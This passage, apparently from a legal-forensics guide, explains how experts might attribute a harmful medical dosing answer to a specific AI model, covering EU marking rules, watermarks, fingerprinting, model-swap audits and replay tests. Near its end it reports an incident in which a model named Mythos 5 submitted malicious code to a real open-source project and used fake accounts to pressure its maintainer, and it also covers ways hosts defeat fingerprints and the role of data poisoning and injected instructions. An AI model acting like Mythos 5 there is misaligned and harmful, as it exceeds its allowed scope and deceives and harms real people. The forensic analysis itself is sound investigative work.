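A valid signature proves that the holder of the company's key signed this statement about this file. Anthropic says its credential means only that Claude was involved in producing the file. It does not prove that the dose was right, that Claude designed the chart, or that a particular customer asked for it. Someone who stole the signing key could sign a false statement, so the expert should check whether the certificate was still valid at the time of signing.

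Taking a screenshot of the chart, converting it to another format or saving it again can strip the signed metadata, and the new file may show no trace of it. A hospital record system that compresses images could do this to every file it receives, so the expert should export the chart from the earliest system that held it. A chart without signed metadata could have come from A, another model or a person.

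The credential may also never have existed. Anthropic adds one only where a platform offers Claude's own file features. If the German firm's software had drawn the chart from numbers that A supplied as text, the image would carry no credential from A.

### Who has to mark outputs in the European Union

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form so that others can detect that it is AI-generated. The marking must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems, as far as technically feasible. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the transparency duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed the logging duties.

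The duty falls on the provider of the AI system, which in the clinic's case is the German firm, even when C or D writes the answer. The weights of an open-weight model do not contain this kind of watermark. The software that draws each token adds it, so the firm would have to ensure that the hosting companies turn it on. If the hosts used the firm's key, the mark would link an answer from C to the assistant and rule out the nurse's chatbot, but it would not identify the model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2026 treat some narrowly defined business-to-business uses separately, and the firm may argue that a tool for clinic staff is one of them.

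The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which the Commission published in June 2026, turns the duty into detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary and does not prove that a company complies with the Act, but companies that do not sign must show their national authority that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the section for providers.

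For most kinds of content, signatories must use both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Text that people can copy out of its file needs only the watermark, because it cannot reliably keep metadata. The Code requires that watermark only for texts longer than 200 tokens. The clinic's answer has exactly 200, so B's provider could leave it unmarked without breaking its commitment. Claude's watermark has no minimum length, but it is harder to detect in shorter answers.

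Signatories must also keep existing metadata marks on content that their systems transform, as far as they can, and forbid users from deliberately stripping them. These rules would protect the credential on A's dosing chart if another signatory's tool resized it, but they would not bind the clinic's record software.

The detection duties are more useful to a litigant. Signatories must let the public check for their marks for free. They may restrict detectors for copied text to verified experts with a legitimate need while the results remain less reliable. A court-appointed expert should have a strong case for access. The law firm PLMJ says users can export a result with a digital signature, a hash, an identifier and a timestamp. The other side could then confirm that the expert tested the agreed text and did not alter the result.

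An expert with a text of unknown origin now has to ask each provider in turn. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, explains that signatories must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, through either a common query standard or a readable marker in the content that points to the right detector. A shared search would produce more chance matches unless the detectors' thresholds account for the number of providers checked.

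Signatories must test their marking before launch, including on short texts and after paraphrasing and translation, and must keep records of how they comply. The patient's lawyer should ask for these records in any disclosure request. The error rates in them would come from A's actual detector, so they would be better evidence than figures for the public version of SynthID-Text.

Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Morgan Lewis (2026) advised businesses that use other companies' AI to ask whether their providers were relying on this transition. Anthropic's list of marked models now includes several from before August, but it shows four of them, including Claude Opus 4.6, with only one of the three kinds of marking that newer models have. A company may have turned on the mark at different times for different versions and cloud services, so the expert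 should obtain the relevant date before testing an old answer.

If the German firm failed to mark an answer after the duty began, national authorities could act against it, but the patient would gain little. The marking rule is meant to reduce deception and manipulation, not to prevent overdoses, so breaking it would probably not trigger the Product Liability Directive's presumption that the product was defective.

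## Identifying a model from how it behaves

If an answer has no watermark, or editing has destroyed it, an expert can still compare the answer's wording with each model's usual wording. Models differ in vocabulary, punctuation, sentence length and the way they refuse requests. This comparison, called fingerprinting, measures similarity, so its conclusions are generally probabilistic, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*.

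Lawyers may want to know which model wrote a text, which model is behind a service, or whether one model derives from another. In the clinic's case, they might ask whether A wrote the paragraph about the dose, whether the hosting company that advertises C runs C, and whether its copy of C is modified. The clinic has only one paragraph and can't get more of it, but a service will produce thousands of fresh answers on request. A high accuracy rate from tests of services therefore does not apply to the paragraph.

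### Which model wrote a text

The expert should first collect reference samples from every model that could plausibly have written the disputed answer. Each model answers several hundred medical questions in Portuguese, under the German firm's standing instructions and settings, and the expert edits some of the answers as heavily as the staff edited the disputed one. The expert then trains a classifier on most of the samples and tests it on the rest to measure how often it identifies the wrong model. The expert classifies the disputed answer only after this test.

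*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, one of the most accurate methods so far. ATLAS starts with one open-weight language model and trains a separate copy on text from each model family, such as GPT or Claude. Each copy then gives a probability for every token in the disputed text. Suppose the GPT copy gives the word "daily" a probability of 20% and the Claude copy gives it 10%. In the simplest setting, GPT scores 1 for that token and Claude scores 0.5, the ratio of the two probabilities. Scores are always between 0 and 1, so one strange word cannot decide the result. ATLAS averages each family's scores over the whole text and names the family with the highest average.

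The researchers tested ATLAS on English texts from five model families. The texts were 90 to 220 words long, about the length of the clinic's answer. A random guess at the family would be right 20% of the time.

| Text that ATLAS had to attribute | Right family |
|---|---|
| Same versions and subjects as in training | 99.7% |
| Same versions, new subjects and instructions | 98.0% |
| Newer versions, same subjects | 84.3% |
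| Newer versions, new subjects and instructions | 74.3% |
| Human writing that a model had revised or continued | 41.9% |

The last row comes from a separate benchmark of seven small open-weight models, where a random guess would be right 14% of the time. The clinic's staff did the reverse and edited a model's text, so the loss may be smaller. It is still another reason to test the answer in the German firm's log rather than the one in the patient's file.

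The rows for newer versions show why the expert needs samples from the version that was running on 3 March. If A's provider has retired that version, the expert has to train on samples from a successor. Ko and colleagues only trained on older versions and tested on newer ones, but accuracy would probably also fall when training on a newer version and testing on an older one.

The errors were also skewed towards Claude. When both the version and the subject changed, ATLAS attributed 52.5% of Gemini's texts and 24.2% of GPT's to Claude, and correctly attributed more than 92% of Claude's own. It was therefore less than twice as likely to name Claude for a text by Claude as for one by Gemini. If those were the only two candidates and equally likely beforehand, a verdict of "Claude" would raise the probability of Claude from 50% to about 65%. An expert who reported only the overall accuracy of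 74% would mislead the court, which should ask for the error rate between each pair of candidates.

The expert may have more evidence if the firm kept other answers from the same day. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) treats a set of texts as a sample and tests whether most of them came from one target model, even if another model wrote some. It applies this test to computer code. The test would suit a dispute over a service that always uses the same model, but the German firm's assistant chooses among four models for each question. Even proof that model A wrote most of the day's answers would therefore be weak evidence that it wrote the disputed one.

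### The closed candidate list

A classifier built to choose among four models must name one of them, even when a fifth model wrote the text. Its percentages hide this because they always add up to 100% across the four candidates. Suppose the classifier compares copies of models A, B, C and D, and A's copy is ten times as likely to produce the text as each of the others. The scores are 10, 1, 1 and 1, so the classifier reports a 77% probability for A. If a fifth model is a thousand times as likely as A's copy to produce the text, its score is 10,000, and A's share should be about 0.1%. The classifier still reports 77% because it doesn't include the fifth model.

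An experiment by Ko and colleagues shows how convincing a misattribution can look. They trained ATLAS on GPT, Claude and Gemini only, then gave it texts by models from other companies. It attributed 93.8% of the texts by MiniMax-M2.7, 85.2% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and 84.7% of those by GLM 5.2 to Claude, and 90.6% of those by DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. The researchers present these figures as a measure of which known family each model most resembles, but someone in court could easily present them as proof that Claude or GPT wrote the texts.

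Allowing the answer "none of these" does not reliably solve the problem. ATLAS could reject a text if none of its adapted copies explained it better than the original model did. It rejected 68% of the texts by Falcon3 and 75% of those by Granite, two unrelated models, but no more than 0.4% of those by MiniMax, Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek. It therefore failed on the models that most resembled a candidate, which are also the most likely to cause a wrong attribution.

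Image tests have a similar weakness. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) reports on a classifier trained on images from 17 generators and tested on images from those and 10 others. It was usually less confident about images from the unfamiliar generators, so it could flag many of them. But when someone had made a new generator by fine-tuning a known one (training it further on new data), the classifier confidently attributed its images to a related generator it knew.

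*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) criticises classifier-based fingerprints in general because they separate only a fixed set of models, while new ones keep appearing. In the clinic's case, an expert could measure this problem by training the classifier on B, C, D and several outside models, giving it texts by A, and counting how often it rejects them. Repeating this with each model left out in turn gives an error rate for unlisted models, which belongs in the report alongside the ordinary error rate. Without the rate for unlisted models, the expert can say only that the answer resembles A's writing more than that of B, C or D, because an unlisted model might have written it.

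### The ellipse signature

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025), presented at ICLR 2026, describes a much more precise method, which identifies a model from the probabilities it calculates for every possible next token.

Before choosing a token, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. The numbers are the coordinates of a point, and nearly all current models rescale them so that the point is a fixed distance from the origin. With three numbers, all such points would lie on a sphere. The model then uses fixed weights to turn the list into a score for each token in its vocabulary. This step stretches, rotates and shifts the sphere into an ellipse with many dimensions. The shape depends on the weights, so each model has its own ellipse.

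A two-number example shows how the check works. Suppose the rescaled list is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Model A multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 1, giving (1.8, 0.8). To test whether A produced this output, an expert divides it by A's multipliers and gets (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. If B's multipliers are 1 and 2, the same test gives (1.8, 0.4), whose squares sum to 3.4 instead of 1. The output is therefore on A's ellipse but not on B's. In two dimensions, a point could lie on both ellipses by chance, but with thousands of dimensions that is extremely unlikely.

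In tests on four open-weight models, the true source was always the closest match by several orders of magnitude. The method also distinguished the final version of one model, Olmo 2, from a version saved shortly before it. The probabilities for a single token were enough. No test of ordinary text is nearly as precise.

Forging the signature of a closed model is hard because the forger first has to work out the shape of its ellipse. The number of outputs needed grows with the square of the length of the list, reaching about 8.4 million for a list of 4,096 numbers. At September 2025 prices, collecting enough outputs would have cost more than $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and more than $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights that charged as much as GPT-4 Turbo. The forger would then have to calculate the ellipse, which takes about 64 times as long each time the length of the list doubles.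 Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this would take thousands of years for a model with 70 billion weights, but they call the figure a rough guide and have not proved that no faster method exists. Open-weight models such as C and D lack this protection because anyone with the weights also has the ellipse.

The clinic cannot use this method because the test needs the model's probabilities for a large part of the vocabulary, and the clinic's text contains only the tokens that the model chose. If the answer includes the word "receive", for example, the file does not show that the model gave "take" a probability of 31% and "have" 12%. Providers rarely release these probabilities. In 2025, OpenAI was the only major provider that did, for a few models and only through a workaround. Changing the probabilities or the weights also erases the signature.

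Finlayson and colleagues imagine a law that would require providers to give their ellipse to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful output and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check. This would help the clinic's patient only if somebody had saved the probabilities for at least one token. Saving them is feasible, since 100,000 probabilities at four bytes each take up 400 kilobytes. But someone could also save genuine probabilities from several answers and splice them together to support a false text. Whoever holds the ellipse could forge new probabilities, so neither the German firm nor A's provider should do the checking.

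### Which model is behind a service

The simplest approach is to ask the service which model it is, but the answer is unreliable. *LLMmap* (2024) reports that some open-weight models wrongly said they were OpenAI models, probably because their makers had trained them on OpenAI models' output. The service's operator can also instruct the model to give a false name.

LLMmap sends a service eight questions and compares the replies with those of known models. The questions include who created the model, a harmful request that it should refuse, and a sentence in mixed languages. To build the reference samples, the researchers ran 42 model versions under many instructions and settings. They then tested the tool under instructions it had not been trained on. It named the right version 95% of the time, or 81% for a version added to the database without retraining the tool. A separate check for models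 missing from the database was right about 82% of the time. The tool was least accurate on Llama 3 70B, which it confused with related fine-tuned models.

An operator who knows the test can defeat it. When researchers altered the replies to two types of question, the test's accuracy fell by more than half, but it recovered when they switched to other questions. To avoid this, an expert can test the model through ordinary conversation.

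White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, had one AI agent chat with others about customer support, negotiation and similar topics. They collected 240,000 conversations with agents that ran on six base models under 40 system prompts (standing instructions). A simple classifier that used word patterns, punctuation and message length identified the base model with 98% accuracy after a few turns. It could tell a smaller model from a larger one in the same family 95% of the time. Every model tested was among the classifier's candidates, and the researchers could not check its accuracy on commercial services because those do not disclose their base models.

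They also trained a program to decide whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same base model with the same system prompt. The program needs no reference samples from the agent in question. To make the test hard, they gave the non-matching agents the same base model and changed only the system prompts. On prompts the program had never seen, it reached an AUC of 0.768, which rose to 0.943 with 50 conversations from each agent. The AUC is the chance that a test gives a true match a higher score than a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

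A court would need the error rates at a particular threshold. With one conversation per agent, White and colleagues report a threshold at which the test detects 36.7% of true matches and wrongly flags 9.5% of non-matches, a likelihood ratio of about 4. With 50 conversations, the test detects 76.1% and wrongly flags 7.3%, a ratio of about 10. That would be useful supporting evidence, but far weaker than a judge might infer from the AUC of 0.943.

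The method also worked on real services. For five airline chatbots, with the airlines' names removed and the flight details changed, the AUC was 0.867 with one vote per decision and 0.927 with 50. For suspected scammers on social media and messaging services, the AUC was 0.96 but fell to 0.81 after the researchers removed messages that the same scammer had sent in both conversations, so part of the first result came from copied scripts. An expert who compares two medical assistants should likewise remove brand names and stock warnings.

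In the clinic's case, such a test might distinguish the German firm's assistant from the nurse's chatbot even though both run on A, because their system prompts differ. A single answer would provide little evidence. In a smaller experiment, the AUC was 0.87 for three turns of conversation and 0.69 for the first turn alone. Having another model paraphrase every reply also lowered the AUC by about 0.10. A match would not show who operated the service.

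### Whether a service has swapped its model

A company that sells access to one model may save money by sending some requests to a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where their answers come from. The study found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested 24 model offerings from three of the services. Eleven failed a fingerprint check using LLMmap, and three more differed substantially from the official models.

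The consequences could be serious for a medical product. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's official service and about 37% through the resellers. If the German firm had bought access to A from such a reseller, it could in good faith have logged A as the source of an answer that came from another model. Zhang and colleagues warn that a drop in performance does not show what caused it, and that a fingerprint match "supports but does not prove" which model is behind a service.

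In a formal test, the auditor assumes that the provider is honest and looks for evidence against that assumption. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) sets out the procedure. The auditor sends questions to the service, collects reference answers from a known copy of the advertised model, and tests whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) introduced this kind of comparison for language models, with a dataset of a million sample outputs. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) instead ranks each answer from the service among reference answers to the same question. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common. According to the paper, a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so the auditor should use ordinary ones.

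Honest providers also choose different temperatures, add their own instructions and discourage repetition in different ways, and a test can mistake these choices for a swapped model. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) adjusted both earlier tests to allow for 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and found that neither could then detect a provider that swapped the model for 10% of 200 requests.

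The company's own test first measures how improbable each answer is under the advertised model. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test finds the temperature that best cancels the shift. It then counts the answers still more than three standard deviations above the model's expected score, and flags the service if there are more than honest configurations normally produce. Across 26 apparently honest services, the highest false positive rate was 6.9%. With 200 requests and a 10% swap, the test caught the provider at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, it never detected an older release of the same model. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees to the service.

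The auditor needs the advertised model's weights, so the patient's expert could test the hosts of C and D but not A's provider, unless a court gave a neutral expert access. Besides the weights, the test needs only questions and answers, so the expert could also apply it to 200 exchanges the German firm logged in March. This is better than auditing the host today, since its practice may have changed. If the test flags the host, a log entry listing C as the model becomes less reliable, although the test would not show which model answered the patient's question.

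### Whether one model derives from another

The hosting company may have fine-tuned C before offering it, or D's maker may have trained D on A's answers. This matters when the court decides whose work caused the wrong dose, because an error that the host introduced by fine-tuning is not the original maker's. Similar disputes have already arisen between developers. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team behind Llama3-V released it in 2024 without crediting MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, the model they had built it from, and withdrew it after public criticism. The same year, an anonymous user published a model called Miqu, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model that a partner's employee had leaked. In both cases the people responsible for a model acknowledged where it came from, so no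 court had to rely on a fingerprint.

For a contested case, the expert needs samples from the suspected parent, its known descendants, and unrelated models of similar size and purpose. The expert uses the known descendants to measure how often the test misses a real relationship, and the unrelated models to measure how often it reports a false one. If the expert has the weights of both models, comparing them is the best place to start. Liu and colleagues describe methods that look for numerical patterns that survive reordering of the weights and mild fine-tuning. These methods usually fail if the new model was trained only on the parent's output, because its weights are entirely different.

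Without the weights, the expert has to identify the model from its answers. Some developers plant a fingerprint during training to make this possible. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2026) describes a method in which the developer chooses a set of secret questions and a list of possible answers. A cryptographic hash of the questions and answers determines which answer goes with each question, and the developer trains the model to give those answers. If the list has 256 answers, an unrelated model has about a 1 in 256 chance of giving the assigned answer to one question and a 1 in 16.8 million chance of doing so for three. Because the hash determines the pairing, a developer cannot simply find odd answers that a rival's model already gives and claim to have planted them.

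Other fingerprints need no preparation. In *DuFFin*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) combine a model's responses to specially chosen trigger prompts with its pattern of answers to knowledge questions. They tested the method on four base models and on variants that companies and individuals had fine-tuned, compressed or trained to be safer. It separated the variants from unrelated models almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99 on a measure similar to the AUC. ATLAS can also detect models that learned from another model's output. Ko and colleagues tested it on six models whose makers had disclosed which model family they had copied, and it attributed 63% to 94% of the texts to the right family, depending on the model.

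Russinovich and colleagues report that Chain & Hash, their planted fingerprint, survives both fine-tuning and deliberate attempts to remove it. Nasery and colleagues tested a harder situation, in which a hostile host controls the service and wants to hide the model's origin. They attacked ten fingerprinting schemes, mostly planted ones, by interfering with the model's inputs or outputs. Eight schemes, including Chain & Hash, failed completely, and the other two missed 94% and 65% of the fingerprints. The host's customers still received useful answers. The two findings may be compatible, because hiding a fingerprint in the replies is easier than removing it from the weights.

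A missing fingerprint is therefore weak evidence when the other side runs the service, but a match on several planted questions is still strong evidence that the model derives from the developer's. The patient's lawyer should ask the court to let a neutral expert load the host's preserved weights on a separate machine and ask the model the questions there, where the host cannot filter them. Even a perfect match would show only that the host's model came from C, so the maker of C and whoever fine-tuned it could still blame each other for the dose.

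## Running the suspected model again

Besides looking for a fingerprint, an expert who has a model's preserved weights can run two tests. The first calculates how probable the disputed answer is under each candidate model, which is evidence of which model wrote it. The second asks the clinic's question many times, with and without a suspected cause, and counts the wrong doses, which is evidence of what caused the harm. A lawyer should keep these two kinds of evidence separate, because a model that often gets the dose wrong may not have written the disputed answer, and the model that did write it may rarely get the dose wrong.

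### Why the same question gets different answers

The simplest test would be to ask A the clinic's question again, but the same paragraph usually won't come back. One reason is that most current software deliberately adds a random number to the model's score for each token, then picks the token with the highest total. Suppose A scores "take" at 5.0 and "receive" at 4.8, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.9. The software picks "receive", by 5.7 to 5.3, but another draw could reverse the result. The seed determines the random numbers, so the same seed gives the same numbers. The temperature multiplies them, so at a temperature of zero the software always picks the token with the highest score.

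The other reason is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A machine that kept three digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it would round 100.4 down each time, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. The order depends on the type of chip and on how many other requests the machine is processing. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and every later token then follows from a different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one question to an open-weight model 1,000 times with random choice turned off and got 80 different outputs.

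He and the company also showed how to remove much of this variation, using software whose results do not depend on how busy the machine is. This method works as long as the model, software and type of hardware stay the same. If A's provider ran such software on 3 March and kept the seed, one re-run on the same hardware should reproduce the answer exactly. Many services mix types of hardware, so an expert will usually need a test that tolerates small differences.

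### How probable the answer is under each model

Given the question and the disputed answer, model A can calculate the probability it would have assigned to each token of the answer. The expert multiplies these to get the probability of the whole answer, and so doesn't have to wait for A to write it again.

Suppose A gives the 200 tokens a typical probability of 60% each, and C gives them 55%. The probability that A writes exactly this paragraph is 0.6^200, or about 1 in 2 × 10^44. Any particular paragraph of this length is extremely improbable, so that figure does not prove A's innocence, though A's provider might present it as proof. The relevant comparison is between the two models, and the paragraph is about 36 million times as probable under A as under C.

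A court should not accept the figure of 36 million without a test of the method's error rate. The calculation depends on the expert having the exact input, instructions and settings, and an error in any of them can shift all 200 probabilities. It also leaves out any model that nobody scored, including B until B's provider allows a test. The expert should have A and C write several hundred answers to similar questions, score each answer under both models, and count the mistakes. If the method attributes 2 of C's 500 answers to A, the error rate supports a likelihood ratio of about 250.

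The token probabilities can also help show who introduced the wrong dose, which a watermark could not. Suppose only the patient's file survives and it lists 500 mg. If A gives "50" a probability of 97% at that point and "500" a probability of 0.01%, a typing error is the more likely explanation. If A gives "500" a probability of 10%, the model is a much more plausible source. The expert would still need an estimate of how often the clinic's staff mistype doses.

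### Checking the answer against saved records

If the log contains the seed, the expert can recreate the random numbers, find the token A would have chosen at each position and compare it with the token in the text. Karvonen and colleagues call this method Token-DiFR. Where the two tokens differ, the score is the gap between their totals, so a near tie counts for little.

In tests on three open-weight models, more than 98% of tokens matched between the original run and the check. If A wrote the clinic's answer, the expert should therefore find about four mismatches or fewer in 200 tokens. The method distinguished a model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, because a slightly altered copy often matched the original on more than 95% of tokens. For one of the three models, the test could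 not reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the two runs used different types of hardware.

The clinic's paragraph is therefore long enough to reveal a large difference but may be too short to distinguish C from a slightly modified version of C. The main experiments compared altered copies of the same model. An unrelated model should be easier to distinguish, but an expert would have to test that.

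A wrong seed in the log would make a genuine answer fail the test, because the method flags a wrong seed as readily as heavy compression. Without a seed, the expert has to rely on average probabilities, and detecting some changes, such as compression, then takes five to ten times as much text. A dishonest host can also defeat that calculation by adjusting the temperature. But if the German firm set the temperature to zero, the expert doesn't need a seed and can check whether each token was the one to which A gave the highest probability.

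A second method requires the provider to save extra data while the model is writing. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) uses the list of numbers with which a model represents the text so far. Every 32 tokens, the software saves a compressed copy of the 128 largest numbers, because rounding affects those least. This takes 258 bytes each time, or less than 2 kilobytes for the clinic's answer. An expert later runs the same text through the claimed model and compares the numbers. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 differ substantially, or if the smaller differences among the rest are too large.

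Ong and colleagues report no false positives and no false negatives. Across different chips and software, genuine runs had at most 28 substantial differences, and runs with altered instructions had at least 67. However, the researchers chose the thresholds after analysing the same error statistics, which makes the result look better. Even in a fresh test, zero errors in 400 trials would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.75%. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that slight fine-tuning and minor changes to the instructions are much harder to detect.

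A more basic objection, from Karvonen and colleagues, is that such a record proves that the model processed a text, not that it wrote the text. A host that answered the clinic with a cheap model could run the finished answer through C afterwards and save a perfect record. The seed check makes this much harder, because the text must also contain the tokens that C would have chosen with that seed.

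Both methods need the weights, and a preservation letter can't create records that nobody saved at the time.

### What a missing version or instruction costs

If only a later version of A survives, a poor score might mean that A did not write the answer, or that A has changed since March. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, call for a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the exact model version, settings and retrieved documents that produced it.

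If the German firm still has other logged answers from the March version, the expert can use them to estimate how much A has changed. If the successor attributes only 60% of those answers to A, its failure to attribute the disputed answer to A is only weak evidence that A did not produce it.

Missing system instructions have a similar effect. In the TOPLOC experiments, adding a short instruction to praise tacos in every response produced at least 67 substantial differences. If the German firm has lost its system instructions, a genuine answer by A could fail the check for that reason alone. The expert can reconstruct the instructions from other answers or from an employee's memory, but must try the same reconstructions on B, C and D. Otherwise the expert could keep rewording the instructions until A fits.

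Losing the model's instructions may be a bigger problem when the question is what caused the harm. If the instructions told the model to give adult doses and the patient was a child, replays without them would test a system the clinic never used.

### Would the harm have happened anyway?

When a court asks whether the answer caused the injury, it is asking what would have happened without that answer, so the expert has to specify what would have replaced it. The assistant might have displayed nothing, leaving the clinician to choose a dose, another model might have answered, or model A might have given the right dose. Replays can address the second case and, in part, the third, but the first depends on what the clinician would have done.

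Suppose the expert runs the clinic's question 100 times through A and 100 times through C, using the logged instructions and settings. Two pharmacists, who don't know which model wrote which answer, check the doses. A gives a wrong dose 12 times and C does so 3 times.

| | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses in 100 replays | 12 | 3 |
| Plausible range for the true rate | 6% to 20% | 1% to 9% |

If the two models had the same true error rate, a gap this wide would appear in only about 3% of such experiments. A is therefore probably more error-prone on this question. Its measured error rate is 4 times the other model's, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 14.

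The counts are weak evidence of which model wrote the answer. If A and C were equally likely beforehand, a wrong dose would raise the probability that A wrote it from 50% to 80%. An expert who has already scored the whole text must not add this as a separate finding, because the score already includes the dose. The particular error also matters. If the disputed answer said 500 mg, and only one of A's 12 wrong answers but all three of C's said the same, the replays would favour C by three to one.

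Suppose the log proves that A wrote the answer, and A's provider argues that C could have made the same mistake. Suppose also that if the clinic asked the question on 100 occasions, A would be wrong on 12 and C on 3. If C's three errors all fall among A's 12, replacing A with C would have avoided nine of A's errors, or 75%. If none of them do, it would have avoided all 12. If the errors are independent, the figure is 97%. In each case, the injury would probably not have occurred if C had answered.

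An English judge might accept the 75% figure, but 100 replays are too few to rely on. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be as low as 14%. With 1,000 replays of each model and the same proportions, the lower bound would be about 63%. Replays cost little, so a party that stops at 100 should explain why.

None of these figures determines what happened on 3 March. A log showing that A got the dose wrong once is consistent with A usually getting it right, and a 12% error rate does not prove that A made this particular error. A answers correctly 88% of the time when the question is replayed through it alone, so the injury depended partly on chance as well as on the choice of model.

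### Replays of an attack at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has used replays to investigate an incident. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge 122 times on seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code.

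AISI had started the runs itself, so nobody disputed which model had acted, but it was unclear why it had attacked. Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated person, so it might have attacked only because of that mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by changing the information available to the model. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the responses of websites and tools so that nothing reached the internet.

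With about four additions on average, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples. The missing facts therefore probably did not cause the attack, but a clear prohibition would probably have prevented it. This is awkward for AISI as the deployer, because AISI admits in its report that it had not specifically told the agent to avoid social engineering. A court might reasonably find that both the model's behaviour and the missing instruction contributed.

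The incident report also mentions that AISI had misconfigured the task in some runs, making it appear impossible to solve within the rules. In other runs the agent had the information it needed and still broke the rules, so the misconfiguration cannot fully explain its behavior.

Järviniemi and colleagues then used 100 simulated scenarios to test whether another model would have done the same. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

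These rates are less comparable than they look, because the newer Anthropic models suspected far more often that their behaviour was being tested, which might explain their restraint. Astra's output described the tool results as fabricated in 89% of its runs. A replay in an environment that the model recognises as fake may not show what it would do in a real one. The clinic's expert can avoid this problem by sending exactly the same text as in March, unless the replay also requires simulating the assistant's database or other tools.

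AISI and Anthropic were both investigating an incident they were involved in, AISI as the deployer and Anthropic as the provider. They shared findings, published separate analyses and gave METR access for an independent review.

### Sorting the possible causes

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list root causes for investigators to consider. Besides those in the table, the list includes a hidden trigger planted in the model, a user whose prompts bypass the model's safeguards, and gradual drift. It also includes harmful output from a working model that was not attacked, so investigators need not assume an attacker in every case.

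| Possible cause | What it would mean at the clinic | How to test it | Who can do so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Someone planted the wrong dose in text that A learned from | Trace the error to training examples | A's provider |
| Injected instructions | A document pasted into the question hid a command to the model | Remove the document and replay | The German firm, if it logged the whole input |
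| Poisoned reference source | Someone altered the drug database that the assistant consults | Correct the entry and replay | The German firm, if it kept a copy of the database |
| Substituted model | The host ran a cheaper model in place of C | Score the answer under C and check the host's weights | A neutral expert |
| Harmful output with no attack | A working model got the dose wrong | Replay with the original, verified inputs | Anyone with the right version and inputs |

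The tests for injected instructions and altered reference sources work like the AISI replays. If the wrong dose appears 12 times in 100 with a pasted document and once in 100 without it, the document probably contributed. No single test proves that there was no attack, but that conclusion becomes more convincing as other explanations fail and the error persists with clean inputs.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade conclusions by how much access the investigator has. White-box access means having the weights, training data and the process that produced the model, as A's provider does. Grey-box access means having logs, instructions, reference documents and records of tool use, but not the model's internals, as the German firm does. Black-box access means seeing only inputs and outputs, as the patient does.

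In their invented example, a financial assistant starts recommending a fraudulent product. The provider traces this, with high confidence, to poisoned training examples. The firm that deployed the assistant finds, with medium confidence, that a suspicious document in its reference store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own. A regulator who has only the outputs can show a pattern but can't tell whether the fault is in the model or its inputs.

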